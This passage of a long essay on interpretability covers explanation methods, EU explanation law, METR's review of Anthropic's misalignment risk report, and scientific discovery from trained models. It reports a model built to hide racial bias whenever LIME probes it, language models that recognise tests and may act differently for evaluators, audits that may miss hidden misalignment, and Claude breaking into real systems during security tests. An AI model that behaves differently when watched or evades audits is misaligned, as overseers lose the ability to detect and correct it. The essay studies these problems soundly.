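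Running the model is sufficient only in principle, as Shen partly acknowledges by writing that it can take enormous effort in practice. Someone who can run a model on any data may still lack the right data, as the asthma case shows. Language models that recognise tests pose a similar problem, because they may behave differently for evaluators than for users.

The claim that running the model is necessary is also weaker than the paper's title suggests. Shen allows that inspection can be enough for simple models and simple contracts. Inspection is also often enough to reject a model. Anyone who reads that an X-ray program adds three points for a hospital's tag knows, without testing it on any patients, that it is unsafe. Shen agrees that interpretability is especially good at revealing such limits, and gives the example of an image classifier that recognised chocolate sauce by the spoons in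 the picture. Proving a model unreliable with an explanation like this can take far less data than proving one reliable.

Shen also suggests that developers should use explanations to predict how the model will behave, because most users have neither the time nor the knowledge to do so. Developers should then present their conclusions in plain language, including the model's weaknesses, much as lawyers present evidence to a jury. This fits the experiments, in which people did best when someone had already made the checking easy.

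### Models that people can read directly

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects to explaining opaque models when the stakes are high. She argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that such explanations "must be wrong". The explanation is a second, simpler model that imitates the original, and if it matched the original in every case, nobody would need the original. An explanation that matches in 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and a judge or doctor may not know which kind of case they have. They then have to decide whether to trust the explanation as well as the model.

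This is a serious problem for explanations meant to summarise a whole model, but not for every explanation, because a statement can be incomplete and still true. For example, "Without the hospital tag, this patient's score would fall below zero" is correct about one diagnosis, even if it doesn't match how the model behaves on other patients.

Rudin's alternative is to use models that people can read directly, such as short lists of rules. The explanation is faithful because it is the model itself. She argues that these models often lose no accuracy when the inputs are meaningful facts. In her best-known example, a few rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted whether a defendant would commit another crime about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts have used. The pneumonia model with a separate curve for each fact is also both readable and accurate.

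Shen replies that readable models don't match the best opaque ones on many other tasks, and that a model that clearly meets its contract better is more trustworthy. Both arguments can be right, because they apply to different data. With a table of 46 facts about each patient, developers should try a readable model first, since it may be just as accurate and can expose a dangerous pattern. No short list of rules is nearly as accurate as a neural network on photographs or ordinary language, so refusing to use a neural network there could lead to more mistakes.

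People can still misjudge which outputs to trust when a model is perfectly readable, as the apartment experiment showed. Readability has helped more when an expert had time to examine the whole model before anyone used it, as with the pneumonia model. A doctor who has a few minutes to judge one prediction may miss a pattern like the one for asthma.

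## What developers must be able to show to outsiders

A doctor can ignore a program's advice, but most rejected borrowers never see the program behind the rejection. Borrowers, regulators, courts and outside evaluators depend on what a company tells them about its system, but they need different information and have different ways of checking it.

| Who asks | What they need | How they can check it |
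|---|---|---|
| A bank or hospital that buys a system | A general account of what it is for, how accurate it is and where it fails | Try it on their own cases |
| A person affected by a decision | The reasons for that decision | Compare the reasons with their own data, or complain to an authority |
| A court or regulator | The reasons and the material behind them | Order the company to hand over data, records or the formula |
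| An evaluator of a powerful new model | Evidence that the risk of serious harm is low | Run tests and read internal records |

A system's error rate and the reasons for its individual decisions can't replace each other. A borrower who is refused a loan can't tell from a 2% error rate whether her refusal was a mistake, or work out from the reasons for it how often the system is wrong.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

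The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Article 22 allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. When the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

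Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this meant people had a right to an explanation of decisions made about them. The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, which is in the preamble and isn't binding by itself. In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the regulation gave people only a right to general information about how a system works.

The word "solely" also seemed to leave a gap, because a credit agency often calculates a score and another company makes the decision. The EU's Court of Justice largely closed this gap in 2023 in a case about the German agency SCHUFA. The score itself counts as an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it, according to the law firm Arthur Cox.

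### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The Court of Justice settled the question of explanations in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025. An Austrian phone company had refused a woman, identified as CK, a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically rated her a poor risk. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic behind the rating. The agency replied that, because of its trade secrets, it did not have to disclose more than it already had.

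The agency had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also supplied a score that suggested very good credit, which contradicted the decision. In 2019 a federal court found the explanation insufficient. CK then asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling, but the city refused because it considered the agency's obligation met, although the agency had supplied nothing new.

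CK went to court again, and this time the judges appointed an expert to work out what she needed. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers.

An invented example shows why she might need other scores. Suppose an agency accepts anyone with at least 45 points and calculates

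score = 60 + 3 × (years at address) − 15 × (missed payments) − 20 × (listed district),

where the last item is 1 for people in certain parts of the city and 0 for everyone else. An applicant in a listed district who has lived there for two years and missed one payment gets

60 + 6 − 15 − 20 = 31.

If the agency wanted to hide its use of districts, it could give her a false formula, 40 + 3 × (years at address) − 15 × (missed payments), which also produces 31. She couldn't detect the lie from her own score. But an otherwise identical applicant from another district gets 51, while the false formula predicts 31.

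The Court of Justice did not adopt the expert's list. It held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard. The agency didn't have to disclose the full algorithm, but it couldn't use the system's complexity as an excuse not to explain. It also had to explain why the score it sent her differed from the one that led to the refusal.

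The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how different data would have changed the result. In the invented example, the applicant would have scored 46 without the missed payment and 51 in another district, and either change would have got her accepted. An agency could truthfully mention only the missed payment and hide the effect of her district, which she would be most likely to contest. The judgment offers some protection against this, because the explanation must let people understand which of their data the system used.

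The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access when it would compromise a business secret. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. Because an explanation must describe what was "actually applied", a false one breaks the law, but someone like CK may have to rely on a judge to find out whether it is false.

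### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, published in 2024 and amended in 2026, sets rules according to how risky a system is. Three of its articles deal with informing people outside the company that built the system. The dates come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026.

| Article | Duty | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and mark AI-generated content | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for marking content from some systems already on the market |
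| 13 | Make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output | 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| 86 | Explain to an affected person what role a high-risk system had in a decision, and the decision's main elements | Less clear |

Article 86 is outside the chapter on high-risk systems, so it should apply from the general date of 2 August 2026. But it covers only decisions based on systems in Annex III, and the rules for those systems don't apply until December 2027. In practice, people may not be able to rely on it before then.

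Article 86 will help some people whom the GDPR doesn't, because it also applies when a human makes the final decision using the system's output. People can request an explanation if they believe the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, and the organisation that used the system must provide it, not the developer. The article applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right, so someone in CK's position would probably still use the GDPR.

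Under Article 13, the developer must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and when it may be risky to use. The instructions must also describe features that help explain an output, but only "where applicable". This is the general account that a bank or hospital needs, and developers can get most of it from ordinary testing.

None of these rules requires anyone to understand the inside of a neural network. A credit agency could answer CK by rerunning its network with one fact changed at a time, without examining any neurons. The law requires the reasons to be true and understandable but doesn't specify how the company must find them. That seems sensible because there is little agreement on which methods work, but it makes legal compliance weak evidence that a company knows what its model has learned.

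It is also uncertain how strict Article 13 will be in practice. Companies that follow official technical standards are presumed to comply, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The missing standards were one reason for postponing the rules. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the 2026 changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and says they mainly bought time.

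### Explanations that hide the real reason

A company could also satisfy a rule with a wrong explanation from a respected method. Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues showed how in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). Sameer Singh, who co-wrote the paper, had helped invent LIME, the method that exposed the wolf classifier's use of snow. When the data is a table of facts about people, LIME repeatedly makes random changes to the values in one person's record and measures how the prediction changes.

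Records altered this way often look odd, and a program can learn to recognise them. The researchers used records of American criminal defendants and wrote a rule that predicted reoffending from race alone. They added a meaningless column of data and a second rule that used only that column. Then they trained a detector to tell real records from LIME's altered ones and combined the parts:

prediction = race rule, if the record looks real; meaningless rule, if it looks altered.

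This program discriminated against real defendants but not whenever LIME was testing it. LIME correctly ranked race as the most important factor when the program didn't hide its discrimination, but ranked the meaningless column first when it did. SHAP, another widely used attribution method, was harder to fool but still often missed the role of race.

This deception was deliberate, and it would be illegal if a company did it to a borrower. Explanations can also mislead by accident, as happened with Google's unintended penalty on written reasoning, and the agency's "equal weighting" may have been carelessness. In all these cases, someone who receives only the explanation is unlikely to notice the problem.

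An outsider who can run the program has a much better chance of finding that it uses race. If they change only the race in a real defendant's record, the record is still realistic, so the detector wouldn't flag it as a test, and the prediction would change. Reading the code would reveal the two rules even faster. With a neural network, an inspector would need the weights as well as the code, or would have to rely on tests.

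The AI Act gives regulators some of this access. They can obtain the documentation and data behind a high-risk system, but they can demand its source code only if they need it to judge compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. High-risk systems must also keep automatic logs. Investigators of the Florida crash needed Tesla's own software to read the car's data. A logging requirement like this might spare investigators some of that trouble, although the Act largely leaves cars to separate legislation.

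### METR and the claim of low risk

Evidence about whether a powerful language model might cause a catastrophe comes mainly from developers' own risk reports, since a borrower's complaint would not test this. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The argument consists of eight claims, including that the models probably can't do much harm in secret, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.

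METR, a research group that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, published its opinion in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. A model that can't carry out a long sabotage unnoticed is fairly safe even if it has bad aims.

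They nevertheless called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. A method that would produce a low estimate either way gives little reason to believe the risk is low. The reviewers also read an internal version of the report, and they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested because of examples the public version left out.

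METR's agreement depended on what the models could do, and interpretability played no decisive part in it. None of Anthropic's eight main claims is that researchers understand the models' internals. Evidence about the internals would matter most for the claim that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic supports that claim with its alignment assessment, experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, and an examination of how it trained the current models. The alignment assessment is the kind of audit in which Anthropic had used features and descriptions of activations for earlier models.

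How much a clean audit proves depends on how many faults it would catch. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is severely misaligned, and that the audit detects a share d of misaligned models and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the remaining chance is

0.1 × (1 − d) ÷ [0.1 × (1 − d) + 0.9].

With d = 0.9 this is about 1%. It is still 8.6% with d = 0.15, the best success rate of the AI agent that used natural language autoencoders to look for a planted objective. Anthropic's audits use people and many more tools, so they should do better than that agent, but nobody knows their detection rate for natural faults. Anthropic acknowledges that the models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that some misalignment may appear only in situations the audits don't cover.

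The argument that models pose little risk because their capabilities are limited also gets weaker as models improve. Anthropic acknowledges that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale. If they do, the case for low risk will have to rely more on safeguards and on evidence about the models' aims, which METR found the least convincing parts of the case.

### How much outsiders get to see

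Jurkovic and colleagues called their October review "relatively lightweight". They worked only from the internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and its feedback led only to minor changes.

METR had much more access for its next project, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but the added access led it to conclude that the July models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

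Readers can't check most of the reasons for METR's broader findings. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, explaining that it could help competitors. METR had secured the right to disclose the removal and whether its conclusions depended on the missing material. This safeguard is useful, but the public still has to trust METR instead of Anthropic. A borrower depends similarly on a court that examines a trade secret on their behalf, though the court doesn't need the company's permission.

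Whether METR is independent enough for this role is disputed. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. METR discloses that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would disqualify many of them from auditing Anthropic.

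The point about authority is the more serious one, because METR, unlike bank supervisors, has no legal powers. But even voluntary access can reveal incidents that a company has missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases where Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests, and found three. While collecting transcripts for METR in August, staff found a fourth case in a set that the search had overlooked. Anthropic then extended the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

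Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so if the developer's documents are insufficient or the model may pose a large-scale risk. It can request access to the model, including the source code, and fine a developer that refuses.

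## Learning something new from a trained model

Regulators and outside evaluators examine models for possible errors, but scientists sometimes examine an accurate model to learn from it. A model that predicts better than experts may have picked up a regularity they don't know about.

In 2016 the Oxford computer scientist Andrea Vedaldi described an imaginary case in a *Nature* article that *Scientific American* reprinted. Developers train a neural network on old mammograms labelled to show which women later developed breast cancer. The network then flags a woman who seems healthy. It may have learned to recognise predictive signs that no doctor has named.

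Women with a high-risk genetic variant already face a hard choice about whether to have a preventive mastectomy. Vedaldi thought the choice could be even harder if an accurate network predicted a high risk but nobody knew what the risk factor was. Scientists would also miss the chance to learn what it was. Michael Tyka, a biophysicist at Google, complained in the same article that the knowledge "gets baked into the network, rather than into us".

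To learn from the network, researchers would have to find out what it responds to, perhaps a certain texture in the tissue, and describe that well enough to measure it without the network. They could then measure the texture in new patients and see whether women who have it get cancer more often. They would need patients from several hospitals, because the texture might be a shortcut, such as a trace left by one brand of X-ray machine.

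An older approach produces a readable formula from the start. In 2009 Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson presented Eureqa, a program that begins with random combinations of building blocks such as plus, minus and sine, and modifies them until a formula fits the data. Lipson said Eureqa's models usually have about a dozen parameters, compared with millions in a neural network. The program rediscovered laws of Newtonian physics from observations of a system of pendulums. Physicists already knew those laws and could recognise them at once, but a result is harder to judge when nobody knows the right answer in advance.

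### A link between two descriptions of a knot

In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in space, and two knots are equivalent if one can be turned into the other without cutting it. Mathematicians tell knots apart using invariants, quantities that are the same for all equivalent knots. Some invariants, such as the signature, which is a whole number, are algebraic. Others, such as volume, describe the geometry of the space around the knot. The two kinds come from different areas of mathematics, and nobody knew of a connection between the signature and this geometry.

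Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, suspected that a knot's signature was related to its geometry. They trained a small network to predict the signature from geometric measurements of randomly sampled knots. On knots it had not seen, the network was right 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, and never off by more than 2. This was good evidence of a pattern, but it didn't show what the pattern was.

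The researchers then used gradients to find which measurements the network was most sensitive to. Three stood out, all describing the surface of a thin tube around the knot. Two are the real and imaginary parts of a complex number μ, which describes a trip once around the tube, and the third is a number λ, which describes a trip along it. A second network given only these three numbers was about as accurate as the first.

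The gradients did not show how to combine the numbers. The mathematicians worked that out themselves and defined a new quantity,

natural slope = real part of (λ ÷ μ).

With the invented values λ = 8 and μ = 1 + i, the division gives

8 ÷ (1 + i) = 4 − 4i,

so the slope is 4. The slope tends to be about twice the signature, which suggests a signature of 2 for this knot. A simple linear model that used only the slope was right 78% of the time, the same as the original network.

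Davies and colleagues first conjectured that, for constants c₁ and c₂,

|2 × signature − slope| < c₁ × volume + c₂.

Large datasets supported this, including one of about 1.7 million knots. But the researchers then constructed unusual knots from braids and found counterexamples. They eventually proved a different statement,

|2 × signature − slope| ≤ c × volume ÷ r³,

where r, the injectivity radius, measures how narrow the space around the knot gets. If r is 0.5, dividing by r³ makes the limit 8 times as large, and if r is 0.1, it makes it 1,000 times as large. The theorem therefore says little about knots with a very small r, but these are rare in practice.

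The false conjecture shows that a pattern can hold in a great many cases without being a law. The counterexamples were so unlike typical knots that nothing in the network's accuracy or the large datasets pointed to them. The proof covers every hyperbolic knot, the type the researchers studied, and would still hold if they had misread the network completely.

The same paper describes a second case, from the mathematics of symmetry. According to a 40-year-old conjecture, certain polynomials could be calculated from unlabeled graphs (networks of points and connections). The largest graphs in the study had 362,880 points, far too many for a person to see a pattern. A neural network predicted the polynomials fairly well, and attribution showed that one type of connection was unusually common in the parts of the graphs that mattered most to its predictions.

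This led the mathematicians to a way of splitting each graph into two parts, and they proved that the polynomial can be computed from those parts. They also conjectured that every split of this kind works, which would settle the old problem. A computer confirmed the conjecture for about 3 million graphs, including every one up to a certain size. But it was still unproved when the paper appeared, and the knot conjecture had also passed tests on millions of examples before it failed.

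### A class of antibiotics

In *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning* (*Nature*, December 2023), Felix Wong and colleagues measured how well 39,312 compounds stopped the growth of the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* and whether the compounds harmed human cells. They trained neural networks on the results, then used the networks to rate about 12 million other compounds.

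A chemist can use a list of high ratings to decide what to buy and test, but the list doesn't show what the good compounds have in common. For each promising compound, the researchers therefore had a program remove pieces of the molecule and look for a smaller part that the networks still rated highly, which they called a rationale. Compounds with the same rationale formed a possible new class of antibiotics.

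The researchers then tested 283 compounds in the laboratory and found that active compounds were more common in the classes based on rationales. One class worked against MRSA, a form of the bacterium that resists many antibiotics, and reduced infections in mice. These results are strong evidence that the compounds kill bacteria, but not that they are safe or effective in people.

The experiments provide less evidence about why the compounds work. A network might rate a part of a molecule highly because it often occurs alongside another part that does the killing. Chemists could check this by making pairs of compounds that differ only in the supposed rationale. If the rationale is correct, they can change the rest of the molecule to make a safer or more stable drug without losing its effect.

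### Chess ideas for grandmasters

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became much stronger than any human. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could still read many human chess concepts from its activations.

Other concepts may have no human name. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could read concepts such as control of the centre from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from deeper layers with only 50 to 65%. The deeper layers may contain ideas that people don't have, or familiar ones in a form that the test couldn't detect.

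Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for new ideas without deciding in advance what they might be. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations of the game. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with ones it rejected, and looked for a direction v in its activations that satisfied

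v · z(preferred) ≥ v · z(rejected)

at each step, where z is the list of activations and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. If the activations are (3, 1) in the preferred continuation and (1, 1) in the rejected one, the direction (1, 0) gives 3 and 1. Such a direction might represent the reason for the plan.

Most of the directions were useless or already familiar. To find the useful ones, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions involving the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This step eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because these could be described just as well using activations from human games. Out of 1,000 candidates, this would leave

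1,000 × 0.024 × 0.729 ≈ 17.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of the concepts. Each attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
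| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four players improved, which is impressive given how little they had left to learn. But the sample is small. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. If the teaching had no effect, and each of the ten scores that changed was equally likely to rise or fall, at least eight would still rise about 5% of the time.

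The study also had no control group of grandmasters who solved both sets of puzzles without the teaching. The players may have improved simply because they realised that these puzzles rewarded strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but think it less likely for players who routinely look for such moves. They used a better control with the AI students, some of which trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games and learned less. A second group of grandmasters could also have studied random positions.

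One puzzle illustrates what the players were learning. A grandmaster chose to develop a bishop to the square e3, a natural move. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, where it provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and only then retreated to e3. The bishop ended up on the same square, but the pawn's advance had weakened Black's king position, which allowed White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later.

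Strong players know each of these ideas separately, but the combination was new. The researchers describe the concept only loosely and admit that it isn't clear what its examples have in common. The grandmasters never saw a description. If they did learn the concept, they learned it from examples, as people often learn a skill, without a rule that anyone could write down and check.

### DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

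Goodfire's 2026 work with the biotechnology company Prima Mente comes closest to Vedaldi's example. Prima Mente's model, Pleiades, has 7 billion weights and was trained on human DNA and its methylation, the chemical marks that help control which genes are active. Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood. The trade publication GEN reports that Pleiades detected early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease with an 89% success rate, or 97% when combined with protein tests.

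Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* examines how the model predicts Alzheimer's. The researchers expected methylation to matter most, because earlier research had linked it to the disease. Using a sparse autoencoder and attribution, they found nine features that accounted for most of the model's performance. All nine were strongly correlated with the length of the DNA fragments. Cancer researchers already use fragment length, but nobody had studied it systematically for Alzheimer's.

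To test the idea without Pleiades, the researchers calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of DNA, which gave

7 × 354 = 2,478

possible inputs. They selected 11 of these for a simple model that gives each input one weight. They trained it on 81 people, about half of them with Alzheimer's, and tested it on 25 people from another study. They also built models from methylation and from estimates of which cells the DNA came from. The table shows the AUC of each on the 25 people, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

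| Inputs | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Fragment length did best of the three when each was used alone, but the intervals overlap so much that the ranking could change in a larger study. The combined model detected Parkinson's no better than guessing (AUC 0.51), so it doesn't seem to be picking up a general sign of brain disease.

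Choosing 11 inputs from 2,478 using data from only 81 people is risky, because some inputs will separate the two groups by luck. The researchers kept only inputs that were useful in at least 90 of 100 random resamples of the data. This removes some of the lucky inputs, but every resample came from the same 81 people. The test on people from another study protects better against this problem, though it would be more convincing with several hundred people.

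Fragment length might also have nothing to do with the disease. For example, the fragments might differ because clinics processed patients' blood differently from other people's. Goodfire says that such a confounder could explain the signal and that only experiments can establish a biological mechanism. Larger studies are under way. For now, the link is a promising hypothesis, and doctors can't treat fragment length as a sign of Alzheimer's.

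### A discovery and an explanation of the model

When researchers extract a pattern from a model, they may be claiming that it holds in the world, that the model relies on it, or both, and the two claims need different evidence.

| Case | Evidence that the pattern is real | Evidence that the model relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Knots | Mathematical proof | Gradients, and equal accuracy with only three inputs |
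| Antibiotics | Laboratory experiments and tests in mice | High ratings for the rationale alone |
| Chess | Better scores for four grandmasters, with no untaught group | A direction that separates preferred from rejected continuations |
| Alzheimer's | Predictions for 25 people, with no laboratory experiment | Attribution to nine features correlated with fragment length |

The knot theorem is certain, but it is less certain that the network calculated the slope. The network and the linear model were each right for 78% of knots, but not necessarily the same ones. From the scores alone, they could have been right together on as few as

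78% + 78% − 100% = 56%

of the knots. The network might have used another combination of μ and λ that usually gives similar answers. To find out, researchers could look for knots on which the two models disagree and see whether the network's answers still follow the slope.

An accurate explanation of a model may also reveal nothing new about its subject. The horse classifier really did rely on a copyright tag, but discovering this taught nobody anything about horses. Similarly, the link between asthma and a lower risk of death reflected hospital care rather than asthma itself.

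Scientists can therefore tolerate poor explanations better than auditors can. If attribution had pointed the mathematicians to the wrong measurements, they would have wasted some time and failed to find a proof. An auditor who wrongly concludes that a model has no hidden aims may have no later test that would reveal the mistake.

A wrong lead wastes the time and money spent testing it. Goodfire describes its method as a way to decide which hypotheses to test first. Suppose one in 100 possible biological signals is real, but one in ten of the signals a model relies on is real. Testing only the model's signals would then take about ten experiments per discovery instead of 100, even though nine out of ten leads would still be wrong. That would be a great help in medicine, where a single experiment can take years. But nobody has measured the real rates, because published cases are mostly successes.

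### Whether a correct answer is enough

In September 2026, mathematicians began arguing publicly about the value of answers people don't understand. AI had just solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics, according to Joseph Howlett's *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline*. A week later, 25 Fields Medal winners published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao et al., 2026). They accepted that language models can now solve major problems in many fields, but called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. They also warned that mass-producing true or false statements could "destroy fertile ground" for new ideas.

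The signatories worry that people will stop learning from the work of finding proofs. Their complaint differs from Vedaldi's because a proof includes its reasons, and mathematicians or a computer can check each step, while nobody can read the reasons for a mammogram network's warning.

Timothy Gowers (2026) gives an example of such learning in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and started by writing out the differences between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those numbers differ by 12, 18 and 24, and the next differences are all 6. He found that repeatedly taking differences of nth powers always leads to the constant n! (1 × 2 × … × n). He never got near a proof, but he understood the subject much better when he later studied it at school.

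Gowers still didn't sign the letter. Some mathematicians want understanding mainly to solve problems, and others do the reverse. He thinks mathematics has benefited from both, and that the letter could imply that the first group has the wrong attitude.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, raises a stronger objection in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). Nguyen agrees that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but also calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury". Mathematicians already use theorems they haven't fully digested, and no individual can fully absorb the thousands of pages that classify the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry. If a computer has verified a proof, others can build on the result immediately and interpret it later. Nguyen compares this with satellite navigation,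 which gives people their position without the expertise that finding it once required.

Henry Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, replies in effect that answers can't be cleanly separated from understanding. People who lack the relevant understanding can't work out what to ask. A scientist has to come up with new questions, unlike a navigator, who always has the same one.

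The economist Tyler Cowen (2026), in *The mathematicians rebel against AI*, expects something similar in economics, where fewer people may know the field's basic insights themselves once AI can supply the answers. Cowen finds this disturbing but still expects enormous benefits to economic science. In the second response that Proofs and Prompts published, M. Levent Doğan agrees with the signatories about understanding but points out that universities have rewarded mathematicians for how many papers they produce. Doğan thinks the declaration missed a chance to change that.

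Nguyen is right that a correct answer can be valuable by itself, as aspirin was before anyone knew how it relieved pain. Doctors could save lives by using an accurate mammogram network to decide whom to examine more often, even before anyone has identified the signs it uses. But when bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic, chemists need to know which part of the molecule they can change.

Mathematicians could already calculate a knot's signature easily and exactly, so a network that predicted it correctly 78% of the time was no use to them unless it helped them understand knots. They trained it only to find out whether there was a connection to look for.

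## Would interpretability have prevented the crash?

Interpretability would probably not have prevented the 2016 Tesla crash. Carmakers already knew from track tests that automatic braking might not respond to a truck crossing the road. But several things probably went wrong at once, and examining the camera's software could have helped with some of them. Interpretability is more useful for newer cars, in which a single network may do most of the driving.

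### Five explanations for the missing braking

The table lists the evidence that would support each explanation of why the car did not brake, and where investigators could get it. The table assumes that the camera's software was a neural network, which neither agency confirmed.

| Explanation | Supporting evidence | What inspecting the network could add | Simpler source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trailer had too little contrast with the sky | The camera detects dark trailers but misses white ones | Whether the trailer's edges registered in the activations | Saved images, or a track test with trailers of two colours |
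| The camera's software had no category for the side of a trailer | It fails to classify trailers from the side in any light | Whether any feature responds to the sides of trailers | The list of target types, or a test with side-view pictures |
| The radar was for vehicles moving in the same direction | It misses or discards vehicles that cross the road | Nothing | The radar's specification, or a recording of its signal |
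| Both sensors had to agree | One sensor detected the trailer and the other did not | Only what the camera detected | A log of each sensor's detections |
| Emergency braking was for rear-end collisions | It fails with crossing vehicles of every kind | Nothing | The specification, or a track test |

All five can be true together, and the decision to design the system to prevent rear-end collisions explains much of the rest. Engineers with that goal will collect pictures of the backs of vehicles, tune the radar to traffic moving in the same direction and, to avoid false alarms, require both sensors to agree.

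Looking inside the network seems most useful for testing Tesla's own explanation, that the white trailer blended into the bright sky. If the car had saved its images, researchers could have checked whether the network detected the trailer's edges. But they could also have tested the explanation by pulling a white trailer and a dark one across a test track. If the car braked only for the dark one, contrast would matter, whereas braking for neither would mean colour couldn't be the main problem. NHTSA's track tests suggest the car would brake for neither, because it also failed to respond effectively to a realistic dummy vehicle, though the agency did not report a comparison of colours.

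The missing category can't be the whole explanation either, because the car could also brake for some objects it couldn't classify. In a reply to Mobileye quoted in Electrek's *Tesla elaborates on Autopilot’s automatic emergency braking capacity over Mobileye’s system*, Tesla said that since January 2016 the car had braked for "any interruption of the ground plane" that matched a radar signal. The ground plane is the road surface in the camera's image. In that image, the road may have appeared to continue beneath the raised trailer. Tesla mentioned the trailer's height but did not explicitly give this reason.

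An engineer with access to the network could find out whether its early layers picked up the trailer's edges and its later layers lost them. If the edges are missing from the start, the car may need a better camera, and if they disappear later, the network may need more training pictures. But an engineer who only wants to know whether the software misses trailers can find out by testing it on a few hundred pictures of them.

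The camera's network contains no information about the radar, which has its own reason for ignoring a crossing truck. A radar can measure how fast the car is approaching an object:

closing speed = car's speed − object's speed along the road.

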